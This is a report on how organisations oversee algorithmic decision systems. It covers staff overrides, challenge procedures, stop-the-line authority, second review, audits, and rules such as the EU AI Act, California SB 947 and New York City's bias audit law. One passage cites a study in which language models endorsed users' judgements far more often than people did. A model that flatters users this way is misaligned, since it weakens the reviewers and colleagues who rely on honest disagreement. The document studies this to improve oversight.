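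Workers said they had critical discussions about the score less often than before, and believed they were less likely to disagree with it. A falling override rate can therefore also mean that staff have given up questioning the score, which a manager is unlikely to discover without talking to them.

The engineers' success in raising concerns depended largely on how much they were asking the company to give up. One reported a possible error in a safety simulation for construction cranes. Crane accidents had recently been in the news and the company wanted its simulations to be right, so it investigated and found a data entry mistake. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, objected to its whole business but saw no use in saying so, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

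Some engineers got results by tying an ethical concern to a practical one. One researcher worried that software for identifying people from their faces could be biased or used for surveillance. He raised this with his managers, but also argued that the team was too small to build it. They switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. An argument about staffing may stop working once a company hires more people, even though the ethical concern would remain.

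Concerns that nobody can measure are especially easy to dismiss. Ali and Christin (2023), who studied ethics staff at technology companies, note that ethical values are hard to quantify. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that common practices such as model cards favour numerical evidence and can push aside complaints based on personal experience. If so, ethics staff are in the same position as OpenAI's testers, who had only a feeling to set against good test results.

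According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Norwegian researchers found that over half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The survey covered projects of all kinds, so it does not measure how many had doubts about a decision system.

Staff who feel that objecting is futile need a reply from someone who can change the system, and a visible change when they are right. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study of several weeks of public debate in 2010 about whether to approve ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia. Contributors objected to some of its decisions, and a committee took up their objections with the developers, who refined its rules and limited its authority. Error rates later fell. But Wikipedia's contributors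 are volunteers who argue in public and have no pay to lose, so employees may need more protection before they object as freely.

Even when management drops a system, staff may not know whether they influenced the decision. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American that managers treated nurses' questions about a wearable monitor as resistance to technology. The hospital stopped using the device after a trial of about a year and said its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors. If the nurses' complaints contributed to that decision, telling them so would have given them a reason to speak up next time.

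An employer could measure these barriers separately in a staff survey. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) has one question on whether people can voice their views on ethical practice and another on whether they believe institutions would deal properly with reported concerns. Staff who feel able to voice their views but doubt that their concerns would be dealt with properly do not need training in speaking up.

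### Staff who welcome the systems

Many staff like the software they use. A lung radiologist who had moved from a hospital without the AI tool called it "mission-critical". In Allegheny County, all four supervisors and four of the nine call workers said the score helped when they were unsure or in a hurry. One thought it might correct for her own prejudices, for example when a dirty house made her think worse of a family. Another had often been surprised by which cases supervisors closed before the score was introduced, and thought decisions had since become more consistent.

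As that last comment suggests, the alternative to a flawed system may be a flawed manager. Still, only 15% of 1,397 American adults polled in March 2026 said they would be willing to work for an AI supervisor that assigned tasks and set schedules, as reported in ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026).

Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) found that 44% of nurses used AI and that 86% of those users were satisfied or somewhat satisfied. The satisfied users were about 38% of all the nurses, and nearly half of nurses said AI had saved them little or no time. The company runs a hiring platform for nurses and has a commercial interest in favourable findings, while the union has an interest in unfavourable ones. Both surveys could still be accurate, because a nurse may like a program that drafts her notes but resent a score used to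 set how many patients she must look after.

Staff may also be more enthusiastic about a tool they helped create. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed software to predict which patients would develop bedsores. A hospital executive told Scientific American that many staff use it, partly because the nurse trains her colleagues herself.

### Colleagues as part of the oversight

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends more on relations between people than on the relation between one person and one system, which is the focus of most rules and experiments. The relations Banks describes are those among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. On this view, expertise develops as colleagues question one another's judgements, so a reviewer who works alone will gradually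 become worse at spotting errors.

Banks fears that AI will reduce such conversations, because a precise score or a fluent answer makes a colleague's opinion seem unnecessary. She cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. That study did not follow reviewers at work, so her conclusion about oversight is a prediction.

Officially, one call worker and one supervisor handle each report in Allegheny County, but according to interviews, staff sat close together and discussed scores that puzzled them. Among the engineers interviewed, one felt like an outcast as the only person in the office with an ethical concern, while another used the staff directory to find like-minded colleagues and start discussion groups. One engineer thought managers would take an ultimatum more seriously if they risked losing a large group of employees.

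Colleagues can also pass on mistakes. The Allegheny workers learned about the score largely from one another, and shared the false belief that extra children raised it. They needed contact with the developers, who could have corrected them, and the developers needed to hear where the score worked badly. Written feedback was meant to provide that contact, but staff felt it mostly led to arguments about who was right.

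In Allegheny County, the caseworkers who visit families do not see the score. When a supervisor orders an investigation mainly because the score is high, a caseworker may complain that the visit was unnecessary, and the supervisor finds it hard to explain the decision. Caseworkers have met the family, so they may know better than hotline staff whether the score was right.

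## Designing escalation paths and challenge procedures

Allegheny County made call workers write down why they overrode a mandatory investigation, but staff rarely received a useful reply. A challenge procedure has to require someone to reply, and that person needs the power to fix what the objector says is wrong, which may be one record, one decision or the system's whole purpose.

### Wrong facts, missing evidence and wrong goals

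Staff can object that a system used wrong facts, that it lacked relevant evidence, or that its goal is wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set out what a successful challenge about facts or evidence requires. They consider people contesting a rejected loan or an accusation of cheating, but their definitions also suit staff who object on someone else's behalf.

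Let *Y* be 1 if the claim the organisation is checking is true, for example that a student cheated, and 0 otherwise. The system uses the recorded facts, *x*, to estimate the probability that *Y* is 1, and the organisation acts if the estimate is above a threshold, *τ*.

To succeed, a challenger who claims that the system used wrong facts has to show that the record is wrong and that correcting it would move the estimate across the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a correction that moves the estimate from 95% to 94% does not change the decision. Staff therefore need to be able to see the inputs and rerun the system with corrected ones. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend limited access of this kind.

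Evidence the system never saw can also reverse a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call a further fact, *e*, *overruling evidence* if

P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) > *τ* but P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *e*) ≤ *τ*,

or the other way round. Suppose software puts the chance that a student cheated at 95%, based on the text of an essay. The student then produces dated drafts that bring the chance down to 30%. The software made no mistake with the information it had, but the school should still drop the accusation.

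Freiesleben and colleagues prove that someone who judged probabilities perfectly would, on average, make no more mistakes with extra evidence than without it. This holds when both kinds of mistake count equally; otherwise, extra evidence may increase the number of mistakes while reducing the total harm. In practice, nobody can calculate exactly how far a set of drafts should move the estimate, so the challenger has to argue for the size of the change. An organisation can make this easier by keeping counts of outcomes in similar cases.

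A strange explanation is weak grounds for reversing a decision. For example, a tool that explains a credit model might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. This suggests that the model misjudges similar applicants who ask for larger loans, but it may still be right about her. Staff should send these explanations to the developers instead of treating them as proof that the decision was wrong.

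Disagreement between equally good models is more informative. If three of ten such models would approve an applicant and seven would reject her, a model chosen at random from the ten has an estimated chance of at least 30% of being wrong about her. An organisation could use this figure to choose which cases get a second reviewer, although training the extra models costs money.

Freiesleben and colleagues hold organisations to their own principles, so they set aside the objection that a principle is wrong. That is the most important objection to the patient risk score. Suppose a doctor reports that her patient has a low score only because the patient cannot get to the clinic. Her report supports the low score as a prediction of next year's costs. It may also get the patient a place by showing need, but the score would still be designed to predict cost. The doctor needs a way to object that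 the score should not predict cost at all.

### From a doubt to a reasoned answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for employees and contractors who disagree with one of its established positions (NRC, 2023). Objectors normally talk to a manager first and, if that fails, fill in a form. They identify the position they dispute, explain their own view, propose alternatives and describe what could happen if the agency ignores them. They also rate the urgency and can suggest people for a review panel.

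A programme manager screens the form within 10 working days and may spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement. The agency then has 10 days to set up a panel, normally of three people, including one from the objector's list. The chair cannot be the objector's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the objector, which makes it harder for the panel to replace the objector's question with an easier one. The panel has 75 days to report, and a senior manager then has 30 days to issue a decision, with reasons that an independent reader could follow. Employees can appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations, who aims to answer within 77 days.

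The panel's findings do not bind the senior manager, who normally runs the office that produced the disputed document. For a decision system, it would be better to have an executive whose own results do not depend on the system rule on the dispute. The EDPS describes what can happen when reviewers have no power at all. In 2020 the UK's exam regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

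The NRC also refuses to reopen an issue it has already considered unless there is significant new information. That rule is reasonable for a policy document, but when a score ranks thousands of people, a second similar case is new information because it suggests that the first was not an isolated error.

The agency aimed to finish the whole process, before any appeal, within 135 working days, or more than six months, and did not always succeed. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency has now cut this target to between 11 and 21 working days. It ranks each objection by its importance for safety and frees the staff who handle it from other work. In two trials of a related procedure for documents still in draft, the agency took an average of 7.5 days, compared with 59 in the past. The trials show that it can answer faster, but they don't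 show whether its answers are as good. The agency was also under political pressure to speed up licensing.

Objections to a decision system need two deadlines, because a family waiting for help needs an answer within days, while a question about the system's objective may take weeks. The person who sorts objections should therefore split any that raise both kinds of issue. A supervisor can settle the individual case, which belongs to what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, while the people responsible for the objective answer the wider complaint. If either deadline passes, the objection should go automatically to the next level of management, so that nobody can block it by ignoring it.

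### Four objections and an audit

Suppose a city sends support workers to households at risk of homelessness. The programme's written purpose is to reach people who are about to lose a settled home. Its score predicts the chance that a household will enter an emergency shelter within a year, and households above 20% get a visit. A case worker meets a mother and her two children, who are sleeping on her sister's floor and have a score of 8%.

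| Day | What happens | What staff record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The case worker contests the score | Score, threshold, software version and inputs; an out-of-date address; a letter from the sister's landlord ordering the family out; a complaint that the score overlooks families who stay with relatives |
| 2 | A sorter checks the objection | Score with the correct address: 11%; 12 of 40 past households with similar letters entered a shelter; a separate reference number for the complaint about the goal |
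| 4 | A supervisor decides the case | Visit approved because of the letter; reasons; how to appeal; complaint about the goal still open |
| 15–50 | Three case workers from two other teams object to low scores | Facts correct; no sign that the families will enter a shelter; all three are staying with friends or relatives; links to the first complaint |
| 50 | The fourth objection triggers an audit | Name of the auditor; questions to answer; temporary rule that every such family gets a phone call, whatever its score |
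| 80 | The auditor reports | How the auditor chose the sample; urgent need in 27 of 60 low-scoring families staying with others and 6 of 60 other low-scoring households |
| 90 | The programme's director decides | New objective: predict the loss of a settled home; reasons and any dissent; date for testing the new version; replies to all four case workers |

Correcting the address alone would not have got the family a visit. The landlord's letter justified overruling the initial decision, because 30% of past households with similar letters had entered a shelter. That figure is a rough estimate from 40 households, but the sorter had no better one.

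Judged only by what the score is meant to predict, the three later objections fail, because the facts are right and a family that can move on to another relative is unlikely to enter a shelter. A supervisor can still approve visits for these families as ordinary overrides, but that doesn't help families no case worker has met. If the city had recorded only whether each objection succeeded, it would have seen one correction and three failures, and might have concluded that the score was sound.

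Four objections trigger an audit rather than an immediate change, because they do not prove that the objective is wrong. The auditor draws a random sample from each group of low-scoring households and asks housing officers to judge each household's needs without seeing its score. The difference between 45% and 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The number of objections that triggers an audit should depend on how many normally arrive. If a type of complaint comes in once a quarter on average, and the complaints are unrelated, four or more will arrive in about 2% of quarters. If the average is three, four or more will arrive in about 35% of quarters. Tracking more types of complaint produces more false alarms. Requiring objections from more than one team makes it less likely that colleagues are repeating one another.

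### Who may stop the system

In the example, the city kept the score running with a temporary safeguard. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a May 2026 self-assessment tool for EU institutions, goes further. It recommends that people who supervise such systems have formal "stop-the-line" authority to pause an entire system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic problem.

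On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the problem isn't fixed before the car reaches the end of that work station. Workers can pull the cord on slight evidence because most pulls bring help without stopping production.

Stopping a decision system is harder than stopping a car assembly line. A factory worker can see a badly fitted door, but a case worker who sees one low score cannot tell whether thousands of others are wrong. Delay can also do more harm, since a family might lose its home while the city investigates.

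Stopping the system is worthwhile if *q*, the chance that the fault is real, is greater than *K*/*H*, where *K* is the daily harm of the pause and *H* is the daily harm that stopping would prevent if the fault is real. Suppose a real fault would do 300 units of harm a day and a pause would do 200. The city should then stop only if it is more than 67% sure of the fault. If it has kept a manual waiting list ready, which reduces the harm of a pause to 40 units a day, the threshold falls to about 13%. Preparing a fallback is therefore part of giving staff the authority to stop a system.

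An organisation could also divide this authority, for example by letting any case worker hold a single decision, a duty manager pause the score for one group, and an independent risk officer suspend it altogether. Whoever wants to restart the system should have to give written reasons. Banks have had a similar arrangement. The FDIC's published version of the 2011 guidance said that control staff should have the power to restrict a model's use. It also said that if validators found serious defects, banks should keep the model out of use or tightly limit its use until the defects were resolved.

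The checklist cites no trials of stop-the-line authority, so this recommendation rests on judgement. Experience with the more modest power to override a result shows that a formal right may not be enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, and advisers could change the result. But the EDPS reports that advisers had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An organisation should therefore check how often staff use their authority and what happens to those who do.

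### Second reviewers and ties

The checklist also recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects. This recommendation has some experimental support. If one reviewer catches 70% of errors, an equally good second reviewer working independently would raise the total to 91%. But the second may be less careful because someone else has already looked, a problem psychologists call *social loafing*.

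Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether people put less effort into searching simulated mammograms when someone else searches them too. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched the images alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second person could not see what the first had marked, there was no sign of reduced effort. Pairs found more targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. When the second person could see the marks, they spent less time searching. They also raised fewer false alarms than the first person, and pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

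These results support a second review, although the participants were searching images rather than checking an algorithm's recommendations. Cymek reviews earlier studies that are closer to that task and less encouraging. In two aviation studies, pairs monitoring an autopilot found no more failures than individuals. In a simulated chemical plant, two people together checked about as many automated decisions as one person alone. These pairs worked at the same time, so separate reviews might work better. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second would also be sensible, and could be done at no extra cost.

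Independent reviewers will sometimes disagree, and the checklist recommends a documented way to break ties, with senior management as a last resort. It doesn't specify the rule, but the choice of rule can matter more than adding a second reviewer. The table uses the earlier system, which makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases. It assumes that the reviewers judge independently and that each overrides 60% of the system's wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones.

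| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 24 | 48 | 64 |
| Either of two reviewers can override | 34 | 94 | 100 |
| Two reviewers must agree to override | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 26 | 7 | 21 |

Adding a second reviewer makes the results much worse if either reviewer alone can override the system's decision. Having a third reviewer settle disagreements gives the fewest errors, but that person has to examine about 110 cases. Letting either reviewer override is better than using a third reviewer only if missing an error does more than about 11 times as much harm as adding one. Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, so the gains from agreement would be smaller in practice.

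The table covers single cases, where a third reviewer can judge without knowing what the system or the other reviewers recommended. A dispute about the objective needs a different tie-breaker. At Facebook, the chief executive decided whether to extend a ranking change, and would not accept a material loss on the metric that staff were questioning. Someone whose success depends on a metric should not have the final say on whether it is the right one.

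### Workloads, planted errors and sampled logs

The checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and rest periods after demanding decisions. These limits are plausible, but the checklist gives no figures and cites no tests of them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, offer some evidence of how people experience this work. They held four workshops with small groups of experts in computer science or psychology, who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

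Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI graded badly. They wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully, and have contact with other reviewers. The groups then designed interfaces on paper, and the researchers combined these ideas with research on job design to produce 12 recommendations. The workshops show what these experts wanted, but not whether the interfaces would help them catch more errors. Still, a button that sends a puzzling case to a colleague would be easy to add to a challenge form.

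There is better evidence for planting errors. Airports in many countries must project images of fake weapons onto some X-rays of passengers' bags to keep screeners alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in displays that always contained one, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms remained rare.

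When students had to look for either a T or an O, planting one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted items help only if they closely resemble the real ones. Realism can be hard to achieve even at airports. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that some projected weapons look unrealistic. A city that planted only wrong addresses might train its staff to notice wrong addresses and little else, and it could not plant a wrong objective in a single case. The checklist also says that organisations should run these tests only when they do not harm staff performance or affect the people whose cases staff are deciding.

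For audits, the checklist suggests sampling decision logs and gives 10% as an example. The sample size is a matter of judgement, and how well 10% works depends on how common a fault is. If a fault affects 20 decisions, a 10% random sample has about a 12% chance of missing all of them. If it affects five, the chance is 59%. The EDPS points out elsewhere that this kind of review happens after the decisions have taken effect. Auditors could reduce the risk of missing a fault by taking more cases from groups where mistakes do the most harm, and by adding every case that staff contested.

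### Protecting people who object

Fear of punishment keeps some staff from speaking up, and a promise of no reprisals may not reassure them. American aviation has a stronger arrangement. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate aviation. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

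An organisation could copy the independent recipient, but confidentiality is harder to achieve. A case worker who contests one family's score can hardly stay anonymous to the supervisor who decides the case. But the person who sorts objections could remove names from the complaint about the objective before passing it on. The NRC lets a manager submit an objection for an employee who wants to stay unnamed, though it warns that it cannot guarantee confidentiality. It does not accept fully anonymous objections, because someone has to be able to answer the panel's questions.

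Pilots also usually know when they have had a near miss, whereas staff may never find out what happened to a family wrongly excluded because of a score, so even a well-protected reporting scheme would miss many errors. NASA can warn others about a hazard but cannot order anyone to fix it. Protected reporting can therefore supplement a challenge procedure but cannot replace one.

The EDPS draws another lesson from aviation, where the label "pilot error" can hide poor training or badly designed controls. In its checklist, it recommends looking for the root cause of every failure instead of a scapegoat. If a case worker accepts a wrong score, for instance, the city should ask how many cases she had that day and whether she could see the inputs.

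### Delay, overload and one-sided challenges

The NRC receives about ten formal objections a year, so it can convene a panel for each one. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a month would produce 100 objections a month if staff contested 1% of them. At two hours each, these would take 200 hours, more than one full-time job. If a screener spent 15 minutes on each objection and sent 20 of them for a four-hour review, the total would be 105 hours. But an overworked screener may start to reject difficult objections too quickly, so somebody should regularly recheck a sample of the rejected ones.

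Staff who can rerun a score with different inputs could also game it by changing entries until they get the result they want, as Allegheny County feared. The organisation could limit the number of reruns, record each one, and ask for proof of any fact that changes a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their approach works best when both sides want an accurate decision, and they leave open who should provide evidence or mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

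People also tend to contest only the results they dislike. Suppose a score is too low for 40 households and too high for another 40. If case workers successfully contest half of the low scores and none of the high ones, 20 households will wrongly miss a visit and 40 will wrongly receive one. If the number of visits is fixed, every successful challenge takes a visit from another household, perhaps one with no case worker to argue for it. Retraining the model only on the contested cases would make it score households too high.

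The city could partly correct for this by reviewing a random sample of uncontested decisions. These should include decisions that led to unnecessary visits, which neither the family nor its case worker has much reason to report.

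## What rules require, and what checks on compliance have found

Most organisations can decide how staff contest a system's outputs and whether anyone must respond. Banks, European companies and employers in parts of the United States have less freedom because lawmakers and regulators now tell them who should check these systems, though the requirements differ considerably.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main demand | Starts |
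|---|---|---|---|
| US banking guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Expert, independent challenge to models | April 2026 (first version 2011) |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Trained overseers who can override the system | December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Delivery, taxi and similar platforms | Overseers with protection from dismissal | December 2026, through national laws |
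| California SB 947 | Employers that discipline or dismiss staff | A person who corroborates the system's output | July 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that hire or promote | A published bias audit every year | July 2023 |

### Banks: challenge with consequences

The 2011 guidance for American banks made effective challenge of models depend on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. In the FDIC's version, reviewers have better incentives if they did not build the model, if their pay reflects the quality of their reviews, and if the bank's culture encourages questions. Competence includes knowing the line of business as well as the mathematics. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers.

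The guidance also suggested that a bank judge its reviewers' independence by their actions, since a separate reporting line does not make them objective. To judge their influence, the bank could check its records for models it had changed because of a review. This second test is demanding, because even competent reviewers can fail it. The lawyers who objected to Robodebt were competent and right, but the calculation stayed the same. If reviews have never led a bank to change a model, it has reason to check whether all its models are good or its reviewers are being ignored.

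The FDIC warned that staff who use a model may keep quiet about its problems if a change looks expensive or if the model hardly affects their own results. They may also take good results for the bank as proof that the model is sound. The FDIC therefore told banks to look for critics outside the business unit that uses the model, as well as among its users.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept the idea but removed much of the detail. They no longer tell banks to review each model at least once a year, and instead let the timing depend on the model. They also removed all mention of overrides, including the advice to track how they turn out. Reporting lines appear once, as a possible source of conflicting incentives between developers and validators, and the agencies treat rigour as more important than the organisation chart. That is sensible, because a bank can separate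 two teams on paper and still ignore one of them. However, an examiner can check a reporting line in minutes but has to read the reviews to judge rigour.

Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The new guidance also covers fewer banks, because its threshold is $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC generally expected banks with more than $1 billion to follow the old text.

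The guidance excludes simple rule-based software, so it would not cover a bank's use of a calculation like Robodebt's. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three agencies, announces a plan to ask for information on banks' use of these systems.

### The EU: people with authority to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the systems perform. If they have reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they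 must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

The two articles describe a capable overseer but do not require an organisation to measure how many wrong outputs that person catches. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had the competence and authority to reject bad suggestions, but often accepted them. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine therefore want the Act to require tests of oversight.

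The Platform Work Directive covers companies that assign work through an app, such as food delivery firms. These companies must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions and must give those staff the authority to override them. The directive protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing this job. The call workers in Allegheny County who were afraid to override the algorithm's score had no comparable protection.

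The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives. If platforms find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, they must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Overseers' protection depends on what their country has enacted, and it is too early to know whether they will use it.

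### California: corroboration before dismissal

California's governor vetoed a first bill on this subject in 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He signed its successor in September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

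SB 947 is stronger than a right to override because it requires someone to find a reason to accept the system's output, instead of leaving a reviewer to find a reason to reject it. But the law lets reviewers corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer for slowness. The scanner records will confirm that she packed few boxes, but they won't show that she spent the week training a new colleague. The law also allows the reviewer to look at her supervisor's evaluations or interview witnesses, but doesn't require it. The rule is therefore better at catching factual errors than at catching a system that has the wrong objective.

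The dismissed packer must receive a separate notice in plain language. It must state that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name someone she can contact. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. If the case goes to a hearing and it emerges that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees, because the employer holds most of the evidence.

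Earlier versions of the bill let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data, but legislators dropped both provisions, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors now enforce the law. The penalty is $500 per violation, although they can also ask a court for punitive damages. The law forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights or help to enforce them, but unlike the EU directive, it doesn't specifically mention the reviewer. A manager who lost her job for refusing to corroborate would have to argue that her refusal helped to enforce the law.

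Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes different approaches in two other states. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to give written notice when a tool is a substantial factor in a decision. It will not require audits, but courts may consider an employer's tests for bias.

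### New York City's bias audits

New York City's law has produced the most evidence about compliance, because it is the oldest of these employment rules and requires public disclosure. An employer may use an automated tool to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has compared the tool's results by sex and race within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

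The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, though other laws against discrimination also apply.

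If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this may not reflect how they use the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 12 men and 8 women, the same ratio for interviews is 0.67.

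*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of these employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The students spent at most half an hour on each employer, so they may have missed a few audits or notices, and some employers may notify candidates by email.

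The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a software score 30% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 35% each, needs no audit, but one that gives the same score 40% and the others 30% each does. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so they cannot tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

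Employers can thus avoid the audit through human review. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who writes about hiring software, told Columbia News Service (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024) that many employers use this loophole by claiming that people are involved in their hiring. Some human involvement is not enough for an exemption under the rules, since a score can still outweigh everything else, but nobody outside the company can check whether it does.

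Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* calculates that a year of daily fines at the highest rate would total $547,500 and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. A low ratio on a company's website would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report that contained ratios below 0.8, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

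### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The employers included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. *Null Compliance* found only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) below 0.8, but it counted individual ratios rather than audits with at least one low ratio. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, a set of 30 would have about a 50% chance of including at least one low ratio. The samples also differ, so this does not fully reconcile the two results. Still, the difference in counting means that an employer could describe the same audit as "98% of ratios above the threshold"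 or "a possible sign of discrimination".

The ratios may not be reliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 20 applicants did not state their race. If all 20 belonged to the group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 37.5%, if none of them were selected, to 54.2%, if all of them were. If the most selected group had a rate of 50%, the published ratio would be 0.9, but the true one could be as low as 0.75.

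Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that reported the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure was 28%.

Some audits contained little or no information about the employer that posted them. The law lets employers pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data was the employer's own. Another 16% of reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In at least one case the auditor had generated the scores at random. Random scores are about the same for every group, so such an audit would show no bias even if the tool were biased.

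Comparisons over time were also difficult. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Employers sometimes overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and it was rarely clear from the reports whether the supplier had changed the tool between audits. An applicant or regulator looking for priority drift would have little evidence. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive run by the enforcement agency, with version numbers for tools and a ban on overwriting old audits. These changes would cost little, but an archive would not reveal employers that had decided the law did not apply to them.

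### The regulator's own record

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These are not proven violations, but a few borderline cases can't explain a gap that large. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it made these decisions.

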